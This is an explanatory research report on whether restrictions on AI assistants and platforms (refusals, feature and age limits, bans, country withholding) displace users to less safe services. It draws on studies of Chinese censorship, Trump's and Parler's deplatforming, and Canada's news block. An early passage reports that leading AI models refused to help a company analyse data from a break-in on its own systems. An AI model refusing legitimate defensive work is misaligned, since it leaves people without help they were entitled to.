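# Do restrictions on AI assistants push users toward less safe alternatives? Evidence from platform withholding and AI use

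## What are withholding and displacement, and how are they measured?

AI assistants are programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation. The companies behind them may limit them by having them decline some requests, keeping children away from some features, or making them unavailable in whole countries. Lawmakers increasingly demand such limits. US state legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026).

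Whether a restriction reduces harm depends on how users respond to it. Some people argue that restricted users move to services with weaker safeguards or none, while others argue that most users do not bother to switch.

A case from July 2026 fits the claim that restrictions push users elsewhere. Soni and Singh reported for Reuters that Hugging Face, a New York startup that hosts AI models, wanted help analysing data from a break-in on its systems. Leading American models declined because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Beijing firm Zhipu AI. In *How Social Media and Chatbot Bans Could Backfire*, Spichak (2026) reported warnings from some experts that youth bans push young people towards less regulated services, though there were no data yet for chatbots.

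The claim that most people do not bother draws largely on research into Chinese censorship. The Great Firewall, the system with which the Chinese government blocks foreign websites, is not hard to get round: the essay *Beware Trivial Inconveniences* recounts doing it from an internet café with a free online proxy. Few people in China make a habit of it. The political scientist Margaret Roberts puts this down to "friction", small costs in time and money that steer most people away without frightening them, as Stanford FSI's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* reports. Even free tools change little by themselves. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Y. Yang gave such tools to about two-thirds of roughly 1,400 university students in Beijing. Among students who received no further encouragement, fewer than 5% used them to read foreign news, according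 to Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*

The best counter-example also comes from China. On 29 September 2014, the government suddenly blocked Instagram during protests in Hong Kong. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) counted users whose Instagram posts carried a location in mainland China. After the block, those people could post only through a virtual private network (VPN), software that routes a connection through another country. The daily count in the sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so 53% kept posting.

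The two Chinese results are compatible. Hobbs and Roberts expect evasion when a block is sudden and the lost service is hard to replace, because people who used the service habitually have a reason to learn how to get around the block. The Beijing students had no habit of reading foreign news, so they lacked this reason. By the same reasoning, users should react more when an assistant drops a feature they use every day than when it never offered the feature. But assistants have many rivals, and users who can easily replace a lost service have less reason to evade the restriction and more opportunity to switch.

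Criminologists have an older, similar dispute over measures that make a particular place or target harder to attack. Critics said these measures would just move crime elsewhere. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures, which yielded 574 observations. They found displacement in 26% of the observations and the opposite, a benefit that spread beyond the measure's target, in 27%. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, when crime does move, the amount displaced tends to be smaller than the gain. These findings show that displacement should be measured rather than assumed, but the percentages probably do not carry over to software, since switching to another app takes far less effort than finding another street to burgle.

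### Kinds of restriction

Country withholding is the mildest social media restriction considered here. The platform hides an account or post from people in one country but leaves it up elsewhere. According to X's *About country withheld content*, X (formerly Twitter) does this after a valid legal demand or when content breaks local law, and normally notifies the account holder. *State & Geopolitical Censorship on Twitter (X)* (Çetinkaya and Elmas, 2025) distinguishes withholding from suspension on the grounds that withheld content need not break the platform's own rules. In March 2025, for example, X withheld the account of Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, which had 10 million followers.

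An account ban removes the account for everybody, as Twitter did with Donald Trump's on 8 January 2021. A platform can also ban a whole community. In a site shutdown, a company that a website depends on, such as its hosting provider, stops serving it, as Amazon did with the social network Parler. The word deplatforming covers all of these removals.

The most common restriction on AI assistants is the refusal, in which the assistant declines a request for policy reasons. A provider can also remove a feature, or limit access by age or nationality. CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026) describes a feature restriction and an age limit that the British government announced in June 2026: under-18s would lose access to chatbots that mainly offer sexual or romantic role-play, and other chat apps would have to restrict "intimate functionalities". In 2025, the companion service Character.AI had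 already announced a ban on users under 18. More drastically, a provider can withdraw a whole model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or a government can impose a national ban. Responding in July 2026 to reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models, Anthropic said it had never advocated one.

Some restrictions leave users a supervised alternative, meaning a permitted substitute that the provider still monitors. In Soni and Singh's two examples, Claude Fable 5 passed cybersecurity questions to an older model, and OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme for trusted users after the July incident. A user who accepts such an alternative has less reason to look elsewhere.

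### Four outcomes for a restricted user

Displacement is restricted activity that continues on another service because of the restriction. If a company moves its routine work to a cheaper model and would have done so without the restriction, the move is not displacement.

Take a user whose chatbot no longer offers romantic role-play. She may keep the app and accept the limit. She may give up role-play, add a second app while keeping the first, or leave the first for the second. The outcomes differ in what happens to her use of each service:

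| Outcome | Use of the restricted service | Use of another service |
|---|---|---|
| Stays and accepts the limit | Little change | No change |
| Stops the activity | Usually falls | No change |
| Adds a second service | Little change | Rises |
| Leaves for another service | Falls | Rises |

Researchers call the fall in the middle column non-use, meaning that a person uses the restricting service less, whether or not anything replaces it. New use means starting to use another service, or using it more, whether or not the person abandons the old one. *Migration, non-use, and the 'Tumblrpocalypse'* (Edwards and Boellstorff, 2021) treated non-use and migration as overlapping forms of leaving after the blogging site Tumblr banned adult content in 2018. *Deplatforming Donald Trump influences platform migration between Twitter and alternative sites* (Wei and Yang, 2025) measured non-use and new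 use separately.

A provider's traffic alone doesn't show whether a restriction has caused displacement. Traffic can hold steady even if every affected user has added an unmoderated app, and it can drop by a fifth because the missing users have all given up the activity. Non-use measures how many users the provider loses because of the restriction, but new use is the better guide to how many people have reached a less safe service. Calculating what economists call the diversion ratio, the share of lost users who go to one particular rival, requires both.

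People commonly use several competing services at the same time, which is called multi-homing. Joining a new network does not necessarily mean leaving the old one, according to a review published by Just Tech of Black Twitter's response to the platform's change of owner. Hugging Face also ended up in this position, using GLM-5.2 while OpenAI's models were available to it through the trusted programme.

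Evasion, in which a user gets around a restriction and stays on the same service, fits none of the four rows. Examples include a person in China who uses a VPN to stay on Instagram and a child who gives a false age. Public argument often confuses evasion with displacement. Spichak quotes an expert who cites a compliance report in which 70% of underage Australian users had remained on social media after the country's ban. This is evidence that the ban let many users through, but it doesn't measure how many teenagers moved to a worse site. Evasion can still lead to new use later. Hobbs and Roberts found that people in China who had acquired VPNs to keep using Instagram went on to join Twitter and Facebook, both long blocked there.

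Stopping isn't always a good outcome either. *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that bans cut young people off from support that well-designed companions can give at any hour. If so, a ban could do harm without causing any displacement.

### Open-weight does not mean unsafe

Much of the worry about displacement concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download and run. A closed model is available only through its developer's interface. Moving from a closed model to an open-weight one does not necessarily mean moving to a less safe one, although people often treat it that way.

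Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, reported in CTC Sentinel (2026) that his team had tested 23 open-weight and four closed models with requests for help with terrorism. Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, followed closely by the Chinese model MiniMax. Hadley concluded that whether a model was open or closed was not the distinction that mattered. The test covered only one kind of danger, and each exchange was a single question and answer, so it provides little evidence about which model would be a good companion for a lonely fourteen-year-old.

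Most use of these models is also routine. In July 2026, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of AI systems, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Businesses can use cheaper systems for coding, summaries and customer service and keep the expensive models for hard problems.

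An uncensored model is one that someone has altered or trained so that it seldom refuses. People probably confuse uncensored models with open-weight models because releasing a model's weights lets anyone who has them make an uncensored version. Anthropic, which sells closed models, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". It also argues that open weights can carry more risk, because guardrails are hard to apply, use is hard to monitor, and nobody can withdraw a model after release.

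How the user reaches the model also matters. A company that hosts an open-weight model on a cloud service can add filters or close accounts, but no company has that control when the user runs the same model on a private computer. To judge whether a displaced user is worse off, a researcher needs to know which model the person now uses, how it behaves and who, if anyone, supervises it.

### Comparing a restricted group with an unrestricted one

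Use of AI services changes from month to month for many reasons, so a rise in a rival's traffic after a restriction is weak evidence that the restriction caused it. Researchers usually address this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group.

In an invented example, an assistant removes romantic role-play in Northland on 1 March and keeps it in neighbouring Southland. A researcher follows 1,000 of its users in each country and counts how many open the assistant, and how many open a rival role-play app, in February and in March.

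| Users who opened | Northland, Feb to March | Southland, Feb to March | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant | 900 to 820 (−80) | 900 to 880 (−20) | −60 |
| A rival app | 40 to 100 (+60) | 50 to 80 (+30) | +30 |

The calculation for each row is:

(Northland after − Northland before) − (Southland after − Southland before)

Rival apps gained 60 users in Northland, which had the restriction, and 30 in Southland, which did not. The estimated effect of the restriction is the difference, 30 new users. By the same method, the restriction accounts for an estimated 60 of the 80 users the assistant lost in Northland.

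These totals have more than one possible explanation. Perhaps 30 of the 60 lost users switched to a rival and the rest did not. Or perhaps none of the 60 switched, and 30 other people started using a rival while keeping the assistant. Only records that follow the same person across services can distinguish these cases. A head count also misses anyone who already had a rival app in February and spent more time on it in March, so minutes or messages are a better measure.

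The method assumes that without the restriction, Northland would have changed as Southland did. A rival's advertising campaign in Northland that same week would violate this assumption. News coverage that made Southlanders curious about the rival would also violate it, because the restriction would then have affected the comparison group too, and the estimate would be too small.

Real comparison groups rarely match as well as Southland. Hobbs and Roberts compared Twitter activity in mainland China with activity in Hong Kong, which has a similar language and culture but is outside the firewall. But the protests were in Hong Kong, so people there had their own reasons to tweet more or less. Çetinkaya and Elmas paired 197 withheld accounts with accounts that had similar numbers of followers, and tested how each group changed after the withholding. They matched only on followers, and acknowledge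 that the pairs may differ in language and content.

### Why one platform's data cannot show displacement

Çetinkaya and Elmas had data only from Twitter. When a withheld account receives fewer likes, its readers may have found the same author on Telegram or stopped reading, and Twitter data cannot distinguish the two. A comparison group cannot fix this, because the missing information is on another service. The limitation is widespread. *The Great Ban* (2024), a study of Reddit's mass removal of communities, notes that researchers have mainly judged moderation by the activity and toxicity of the affected users.

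Some studies look at where people go. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) followed two banned Reddit communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, to their new websites. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) measured attention to banned influencers beyond the platforms that had removed them. When companies cut off the harassment forum Kiwi Farms, *No Easy Way Out* (2023) tracked activity on Telegram, the forum's other web addresses and a rival forum, Lolcow Farm. The study could not identify everyone who moved, because people post on Lolcow Farm without usernames. Wei and Yang avoided this problem by using browsing records that cover the same people on many sites.

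The gap is even wider for AI assistants. A provider can see that it refused a request and that the user did not come back, but not what the user opened next. OpenRouter's rankings count tokens, the small units of text that models process, so they don't show how many people switched or whether they did so because of price or a refusal. When someone runs a model on a home computer, there may be no company keeping a record. Surveys can capture some of this use if people admit to it, and browsing panels can if their software detects the download.

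## What happens to an account's audience when its posts are withheld?

When a platform hides an account in one country, the account tends to keep most of its likes and retweets but almost stops gaining followers. It loses more if most of its readers live in that country. Finding out what the lost readers do instead is harder, because it requires data from outside the platform.

### What withheld accounts lose

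The most direct evidence comes from Çetinkaya and Elmas, who searched an archive of 1% of all tweets from September 2011 to June 2020. They found 4,301 accounts that Twitter had withheld in full, including a large group of Turkish accounts blocked inside Turkey for promoting militant propaganda. Only 197 accounts had enough tweets in the sample before and after the withholding to analyse.

The archive does not record when Twitter withheld an account, so the researchers used the date from which every sampled tweet carried the withheld label. They compared equal periods before and after that date, ranging from 30 to 150 days. They paired withheld accounts with accounts that had no withheld tweets and a follower count within 10% of theirs, and gave each comparison account a pretend withholding date halfway through its activity.

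| Daily figure, before to after | Withheld, 30 days | Comparison, 30 days | Withheld, 150 days | Comparison, 150 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retweets | 24 to 18 | 40 to 40 | 20 to 15 | 31 to 39 |
| Likes | 20 to 15 | 44 to 50 | 16 to 13 | 35 to 48 |
| New followers | 140 to 15 | 65 to 56 | 136 to 10 | 58 to 38 |
| Posts | 86 to 54 | 62 to 56 | 40 to 55 | 55 to 49 |

At 30 days, retweets and likes had both fallen by a quarter, and new followers by 89%. The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the accounts' changes by size, to check whether the falls outweighed the rises by more than chance would produce. Ranking prevents a few very popular accounts from having an outsized effect on the result. The withheld accounts' losses of retweets, likes and new followers were statistically significant over every period.

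When an account is withheld in Turkey, people there who have never seen it can no longer discover and follow it, but existing followers remain in the count even if they no longer see its posts. The collapse in new followers therefore mostly shows that the account stopped reaching new people. The fall in likes and retweets is the better guide to what its existing readers did.

Two of the paper's claims about the comparison group do not match its own table. According to the text, the group's follower gain changed by no more than 15% and its engagement did not change. In the table, follower gain fell by 14% at 30 days but by 34% at 150 days, and likes rose by 37% over the longest period, although that rise was not statistically significant. Neither discrepancy undermines the main finding. Over 150 days, new followers fell by 93% for the withheld accounts, far more than for the comparison group,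 and the rise in the comparison group's likes makes the withheld accounts' losses larger by comparison.

Çetinkaya and Elmas's conclusion that withholding has "little impact" on how often people post is a bigger problem, because posting fell by 37% at 30 days and by more than a quarter over every period up to 90 days. The comparison group's posting fell by about 10% at 30 days. Posting appears to rise after withholding in the 120-day and 150-day rows, but those rows probably contain an error. Accounts averaged 74 posts a day over the 90 days before withholding, which makes 6,660 posts, but only 32 a day over the 120 days before, which makes 3,840. The 120 days include those 90, so their total can't be smaller.

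The drop in posting matters for displacement. If the retweet figures are daily totals, they may have fallen partly because there were fewer posts to retweet, rather than because readers left. An author who posts a third less on Twitter may also be posting more somewhere else.

The comparison group is also a weak match. Before the withholding, the withheld accounts were gaining followers more than twice as fast as the accounts of similar size paired with them, and fast growth often slows on its own. Their content differed too. In a separate exercise, Çetinkaya and Elmas trained a program to tell withheld accounts from accounts that shared their interests. Given one of each, the program would rate the withheld account as more likely to be withheld about 83% of the time, based mainly on the text of the tweets. Poor matching probably can't fully explain a gap as wide as 89% against 14%, but a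 25% fall in retweets is less secure evidence of an effect.

### Readers outside the country

Withholding hides an account's posts only in certain countries, so its effect should depend on where the account's readers live. Çetinkaya and Elmas checked this with 38 Russian accounts that Twitter withheld throughout the EU and in the UK in March 2022, including Russia Today, Sputnik and the video agency Ruptly. They found no statistically significant change for the accounts as a group.

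Follower growth worsened for most of the accounts that addressed EU readers, as it had for accounts in the older data. Results for the other accounts were mixed. Sputnik Serbia kept growing, though more slowly, and Sputnik Brazil's growth rate halved. RT's Arabic account went from gaining followers to losing them, which the location of its readers does not explain, while Ruptly went from a slight loss to growth. The analysis had no comparison group, and the withholding came within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which must have changed interest in Russian state media everywhere. It is plausible that losses depend on where an account's audience is, but data from 38 accounts during a war are a weak test of that idea.

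The remaining retweets could have come from readers abroad or from readers at home who used a VPN. Çetinkaya and Elmas did not observe where the readers who disappeared went, because both datasets come only from Twitter.

### Attention across the web

One way around this gap is to measure interest in a person without relying on any social media platform. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did this in *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024), using Google searches and Wikipedia page views to follow 101 influencers through 165 bans by Twitter, Facebook, Instagram or YouTube between 2016 and 2021. A ban should reduce an account's reach more than withholding its posts in one country does.

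The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare banned influencers with influencers who had not yet been banned. This comparison group is a better match than one chosen by follower count alone, because platforms eventually banned everyone in both groups. Attention jumped in the month of the ban and then declined. After 12 months, the ban had reduced Google searches for the influencer by an estimated 63% (95% confidence interval 46% to 75%) and Wikipedia views by 43% (24% to 57%).

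Horta Ribeiro and colleagues argue that the true effect is at least this large, because a ban usually follows a controversy, and the attention a controversy draws would hide some of the ban's effect. This seems right for most cases, though someone can also lose a television job or a sponsor over a scandal, and attention would then fall even without a ban.

The reduction was larger for influencers who had been prominent a year before the ban and for those banned for misinformation or manipulation. The effects of temporary and permanent bans did not differ significantly, and the researchers recommend that platforms consider temporary bans. But the estimate of the difference is very imprecise, so temporary bans could still have a considerably smaller or larger effect.

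Searches and page views can also miss devoted fans, since someone who has joined an influencer's Telegram channel has no need to search for the name. A ban could therefore cut searches by more than half while the most committed followers kept following the influencer elsewhere. But the study does rule out the popular claim that banning people makes them more famous, at least in the average case.

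Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that bans work best at reducing attention from people who come across content by chance, such as a Twitter user who scrolls past a post by the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, and that people who go looking for such content will keep looking. If this is correct, the results for influencers probably understate how many users a restricted AI assistant would send elsewhere, because people usually seek out an assistant's answers rather than come across them by chance.

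Donald Trump's ban is the best-known case. In *What Happened When Trump Was Banned on Facebook and Twitter*, Alba, Koeze and Silver (2021) compared likes and shares for nearly 1,600 of his posts, from 1 September 2020 to the ban on 8 January 2021, with those for 89 written statements he issued afterwards through his website and by email, up to 5 May. The median fell from 272,000 to 36,000, a drop of 87%. Commentators drew opposite conclusions from these figures.

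After the ban, 11 of Trump's 89 statements did at least as well as his median post before it. Techdirt (2021), a technology blog, took this to mean that his message spread as well as it had when he had accounts. Joshua Benton, in Nieman Lab's *Deplatforming works, this new data on Trump tweets shows* (2021), took the same count as proof that bans work. Benton's reading fits the numbers better, because half of the earlier posts reached the old median by definition, while only 12% of the later statements did. Trump also published far less, going from about 12 posts a day to fewer than one statement a day.

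Facebook and Twitter had removed the speaker, but his successful statements spread on the same platforms through allies' accounts. A statement about the border on 21 March collected more than 661,000 likes and shares, of which the right-wing site Breitbart accounted for 159,500. Benton points out that these accounts had also promoted his tweets before the ban.

The count has no comparison group. Its first period covers a presidential election and its second covers a former president's first months out of office, so some of the fall would have happened anyway. Likes and shares also don't measure what his followers did next, which Wei and Yang studied with browsing records.

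A politician who loses only one platform may lose much less of their audience. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, studied what happened after Twitter banned the personal account of Congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene. Her following grew on other platforms, and on all of them except Gab, a site popular with the far right, her posts received more likes than her tweets had. This doesn't prove that her Twitter followers moved, since some may have already followed her elsewhere. But she still had other large platforms, whereas Trump lost Facebook and Twitter together.

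### Canada's news block

A much broader case of country withholding began in 2023, when Meta hid news from Facebook and Instagram users in Canada in response to a law that required it to negotiate payments to news organisations. The block was complete by 9 August. News stayed visible abroad, and some outlets kept their Facebook engagement because they had an international audience, according to the radio station 102.3 The Wave. This is what one would expect from the Russian accounts.

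Meta's block on news in Canada may be about to end. *News 'very likely' coming back to Meta platforms in Canada* (Shankar, 2026) reported on 5 November that a Meta executive called the return of news "very likely". Two weeks later, the minister responsible would not discuss the talks, according to *Talks with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal, Miller says* (Global News, 2026).

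The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Old News, New Reality* (2024) tracked Canadian news outlets on several platforms at once, which the Twitter study could not do. It compared four weeks in May and June 2023 with the same weeks a year later. Likes, comments and shares for the outlets fell by 85% on Facebook and Instagram, and by 43% across those two platforms plus YouTube, TikTok and X.

The outlets recovered only about 7% of the lost engagement through the three other platforms. Engagement there rose by 600,000 a month, leaving a net loss of 8.2 million. Even this gain may not be displacement, because it came from TikTok, which was already growing.

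Many outlets had no other platform to send their readers to. Local newspapers had often relied on Facebook alone, and almost half of all local outlets stopped posting there within four months, according to the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *When journalism is turned off*. By 2024, 212 of the 713 local outlets that had been active before the block no longer posted on any of the five platforms. In *The News Canadians Actually See*, Lavigne, Park and colleagues (2026) found that engagement fell by 89% for outlets in rural areas and mid-sized cities and by 48% in large cities from the six months before the block to the six months after. Several big newspaper owners were in financial trouble at the time, so the block does not explain all of these declines.

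Later work by the same group found that large outlets did better. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Like it or Not* (2025) examined the ten outlets with the most engagement from January 2022 to July 2024. Six of them, including the broadcasters CBC and CTV, had audiences near the political centre and kept roughly the same total engagement throughout. TikTok's share of that engagement rose from 4.6% to 73.5%, while the share from Facebook and Instagram fell from 83.3% to 12.9%. Four outlets with right-leaning audiences gained engagement on YouTube, but not enough to make up their losses. Smaller outlets did not recover either.

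The timing suggests that the 2024 report missed some of this shift. TikTok engagement with the six outlets rose most between May 2023, when Meta announced the block, and August, when Meta finished applying it. The report's "before" measurement comes from the middle of that period. If outlets had already begun moving to TikTok by then, the baseline would have included part of the recovery. A recovery in likes also does not show that the same people came back, since TikTok's users may be a different and younger audience.

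Most Canadians kept using Facebook and Instagram as before, and some news returned to the platforms that had removed it, as Trump's statements had. The Media Ecosystem Observatory followed political discussion groups on Facebook whose members had previously shared links to news stories. In the four months after the block, members posted three times as many screenshots of articles as before. There were fewer screenshots than there had been links, but they drew as much engagement.

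Influencers get far more likes than news outlets on Instagram posts about major news events, but it is hard to blame this on Instagram's block on Canadian news. Lavigne and colleagues found that influencers received 84% of the likes on these posts from 2023 to 2025, with news outlets receiving the rest. On X, which never blocked Canadian news, influencers received an even larger share, 89%. They also analysed 160,000 political videos on YouTube and TikTok, and found that influencers gave no source for their information in 76% of the segments, against 31% for news outlets.

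Most people did not react to the block because they did not know about it. In July 2024, only 22% of Canadians were aware of it. By January 2026, 41% of Facebook users and 26% of Instagram users knew that news outlets could not publish there. Lavigne and colleagues asked 605 users who knew about the block what they had started doing since, and respondents could choose several answers. Of these users, 45% had begun visiting news websites directly, 36% used a news app, 17% used another social media platform, and only 22% had changed nothing.

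These answers are self-reported, and the people who noticed the block were probably more interested in news to begin with. Still, the answers weaken the group's 2024 conclusion that Canadians had not replaced the missing news at all. That conclusion was based on social media engagement, which does not include visits to a newspaper's own website.

When an AI assistant refuses a request, the user learns of the restriction at once, while still wanting the answer. Facebook users, by contrast, could scroll for months without noticing that news had gone. Users who are refused are more like the Canadians who knew about the block, so Canada's low overall rate of switching is probably a poor predictor of how they would behave.

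## Where do followers go after a ban?

When a platform bans a popular speaker, most users stay, and a minority also start visiting sites with looser rules. If a whole site goes offline, its regular users mostly use similar sites instead. The best evidence for both patterns comes from January 2021, when Twitter banned Donald Trump on the 8th. Three days later Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, went offline because Amazon had stopped hosting it. In both cases, researchers could track the same people from site to site using browsing records, which the studies of withheld Twitter accounts and of Canada's news block lacked.

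### Removing one speaker

Wei and Yang used desktop browsing records from ComScore's panel of American internet users. They selected 12,400 people who visited Twitter at least once between 1 January and 18 February 2021, and counted the pages each person viewed per day on Twitter and on 28 "alternative" sites. Seventeen of these were social platforms, such as Gab and BitChute, and 11 were news and opinion sites, such as Breitbart. Wei and Yang estimate that more than 99.7% of active Twitter users kept their accounts that month, so the study measures how an audience reacts when somebody else loses an account.

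They estimated the effect with an interrupted time series, which fits one trend line to the days before an event and another to the days after it:

yᵢₜ = β₀ + β₁Tₜ + β₂Xₜ + β₃Hₜ + β₄TₜXₜ + αᵢ + εᵢₜ

The outcome, yᵢₜ, is the logarithm of the number of pages that person i viewed on day t. Taking logarithms limits the influence of a few very heavy users, and it means that a small coefficient is roughly a percentage change. T is the number of days since 8 January, so it is negative before the ban. X is 0 before the ban and 1 afterwards. H is 1 on weekends and public holidays, when people in the panel used Twitter less. β₀ is a starting level, αᵢ adjusts for person i's own usual level of use, and εᵢₜ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. The four remaining coefficients describe what happened:

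| Coefficient | What it measures | Twitter | Alternative sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| β₁ | Daily trend before the ban | +0.0038 | +0.0057 |
| β₂ | Jump at the ban | −0.0013 (not significant) | +0.0585 |
| β₃ | Weekends and holidays | −0.0121 | −0.0151 |
| β₄ | Change in the daily trend after the ban | −0.0041 | −0.0072 |

Twitter use did not change immediately after the ban, and its trend from then on (β₁ + β₄) was very slightly downward, at −0.0003 a day. Use of the alternative sites jumped by about 6% and then declined by 0.0015 a day. At that pace, the jump had disappeared by the study's end on 18 February.

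The Twitter estimates use all 12,400 people in the sample, but the 6% rise on alternative sites is based on only 4,387 of them, presumably because the others never visited those sites. If so, the average rise across all 12,400 was closer to 2%.

The weakest part of the study is its baseline. Wei and Yang left out 6 and 7 January because the attack on the US Capitol had sent people online for news, so the baseline covers 1 to 5 January. Those five days include New Year's Day and a weekend, which leaves two ordinary working days. Desktop browsing probably rises in the first week of January anyway, as people return to work. An error in the early trend would distort both the size of the jump and how long it seems to last. The gain in alternative use lasts almost six weeks when measured against the level just before the ban, but about eight days when measured against a continuation of the early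 trend.

As a check, they ran a similar analysis on YouTube, which banned Trump five days after Twitter did. He had only 2.8 million followers there, against 88 million on Twitter. If the Capitol attack had caused the results, YouTube users should have shown similar changes, and they mostly did not. The exception was a slight downward change in trend, so the slow decline in Twitter use may not be an effect of the ban.

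Most people who took up alternative sites seem to have kept using Twitter as well. Wei and Yang fitted the equation to each person separately and counted anyone with a positive jump, or a rising trend, in alternative use as a new user. The 2,926 people with a jump did not cut their Twitter use at the time, and their later decline was too small to matter. But this definition is loose, because any increase above zero counts and chance alone would produce many of those. The group therefore mixes people who took up Gab with people whose browsing merely varied, and some of those who moved could have cut back on Twitter without affecting the median.

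The new interest in alternative social platforms came from the political right. Wei and Yang grouped people by the news sites they had visited from 1 to 5 January, then compared each group's average daily visitors before and after Twitter banned Trump. Use of Gab, BitChute, Rumble and similar platforms rose by 8.91% among people who had read at least one page from a right-leaning outlet, and by 12.26% among those who had read ten or more. For outlets that lean only slightly to the right, the increases were 2.92% and 4.18%. None of these platforms was among the 30 sites that gained most with left-leaning readers, and frequent readers of left-leaning news used Twitter more after the ban.

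The group figures are before-and-after comparisons with no adjustment for trends. The same right-leaning readers also made fewer visits to alternative news sites such as The Epoch Times and The Gateway Pundit, down 5.23% overall and 12.25% among heavy readers. Wei and Yang suggest that Twitter's wider crackdown after 6 January reduced the reach of these sites. For heavy readers, the rise and the fall are almost the same size, so it is hard to say whether they saw more extreme material than before or about as much in different places.

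### Removing a whole site

When Amazon cut off Parler, the site's roughly 2.3 million daily users all lost access to it. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) studied what these people did next, using panels run by the Nielsen Company, which pays people to let it track their computers or phones.

The researchers selected panel members who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020. They compared these Parler users with people who had spent less than three minutes on Parler that month but more than three minutes on other fringe sites, such as Gab, Rumble, Telegram and 4chan. They matched the two groups on personal characteristics and on how active they had been, which left 400 desktop users and 596 phone users. They then used difference-in-differences to compare December with the period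 from 11 January to 25 February, measuring the chance that a person visited a type of site on a given day.

| Change caused by the shutdown, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Desktop | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 (−10.4 to −4.4) | −17.6 (−21.7 to −13.5) |
| Other fringe sites | +10.9 (5.9 to 15.9) | +15.9 (10.2 to 21.7) |
| All fringe sites, including Parler | Not significant | Not significant |

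On phones, daily use of other fringe sites rose by about nine points for every ten lost on Parler. The first two rows do not add up to the third because someone who visited both Parler and Gab on the same day counts only once in the total. Use of mainstream sites such as YouTube and Twitter did not change significantly, so there is no sign that Parler's users left fringe sites and returned to mainstream ones.

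The estimated rise in activity on other sites may be somewhat too large. The researchers chose the comparison group because its members were active on those sites in December, and people chosen for being active in one month tend to be less active later. Such a decline would make the Parler users' increase look bigger by comparison. The estimate for all fringe sites together is less vulnerable to this problem, since everyone in both groups had to be active on some fringe site to qualify. But with fewer than 1,000 people, the study could still have missed a real change of a few points. Daily visits are also a crude measure, since a person who once spent an hour a day on Parler and now glances at Telegram each day counts as equally active.

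Some closures lead to less complete replacement. According to the literature review in *No Easy Way Out*, roughly half of the QAnon conspiracy theory's followers on Voat, a site similar to Reddit, moved to another site, Poal, after Voat shut down. This figure covers only Poal, so some of the other half may have gone elsewhere.

### Why the two cases differ

After Trump's ban, his followers could still use Twitter to follow sport, celebrities, friends and other politicians. They could also keep up with him there, because his allies went on sharing his statements. They had little reason to leave, and those who joined Gab did so in addition to using Twitter. Parler's users, by contrast, lost everything the site offered.

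The two groups of users also differed from the start. Most of the 12,400 Twitter users probably did not care much about Trump's account, which pulls the average effect towards zero. Parler's users had already sought out a site with loose rules, and they could easily download alternatives with similar rules and people. The heavy readers of right-leaning news in Wei and Yang's sample are the closest match to Parler's users, and they moved the most. The two effect sizes are not directly comparable, though, because one is measured in pages and the other in days on which people visited.

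An AI assistant that refuses one kind of request resembles Twitter without Trump, because the user can still use it for everything else. Withdrawing a whole model or blocking an assistant across a country is more like closing Parler. On this evidence, a refusal should mostly lead users to add a second app while keeping the first, and only if they care about the refused task. A withdrawal should send most regular users to a rival. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues warn that bans on individuals or groups may have different effects from the ones they measured, and that they studied a period of exceptional political unrest.

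Parler was also offline for nearly all of the period that Wei and Yang treat as "after" Trump's ban, so some of the new visitors to Gab may have been Twitter users who had lost Parler. Wei and Yang partly address this problem with a further test, which compared Twitter users with YouTube users in the few days before YouTube also banned Trump. Parler's closure should have affected both groups, and the test gave similar results.

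Other removals happened in the same weeks. Twitter alone removed over 70,000 accounts with ties to QAnon, the Capitol attack or allegations of election fraud, according to *Cross-Platform Reactions to the Post-January 6 Deplatforming* (Buntain, Innes and colleagues, 2023). The researchers measured activity on Gab after all of these removals together. In their sample, posts rose from about 58,000 a day in the month before the Capitol attack to about 129,000 in the month after, then fell to about 74,000 by April, still more than a quarter above the starting level. On Google's index, which sets the peak month at 100, American searches for Gab rose from 3 in December to 100 in January and were back at 6 by April. Parler's score was 1 by March.

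The same researchers collected 234,320 public Facebook posts that mentioned Rumble, a video site with looser rules than YouTube. In a typical post, the owner of a survival skills channel told followers that it had opened on Rumble and asked them to subscribe. Creators were using Facebook to advertise Rumble, often with a link. This removes much of the friction that Margaret Roberts describes in China, because followers don't have to find out where to go. A user whose AI assistant refuses a request has no creator to follow and must look for an alternative alone or hear of one from other users. This is a reason to expect less movement after refusals than after bans on popular people.

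### Do people change, or do only the committed move?

Hate speech on Gab also rose after the January removals and stayed high. Buntain and colleagues say they cannot tell whether people already on Gab became more hateful or whether hateful people arrived from elsewhere. Their measure is also rough, because when they tested their hate speech detection program, human coders judged that more than half of the posts it flagged were not hateful.

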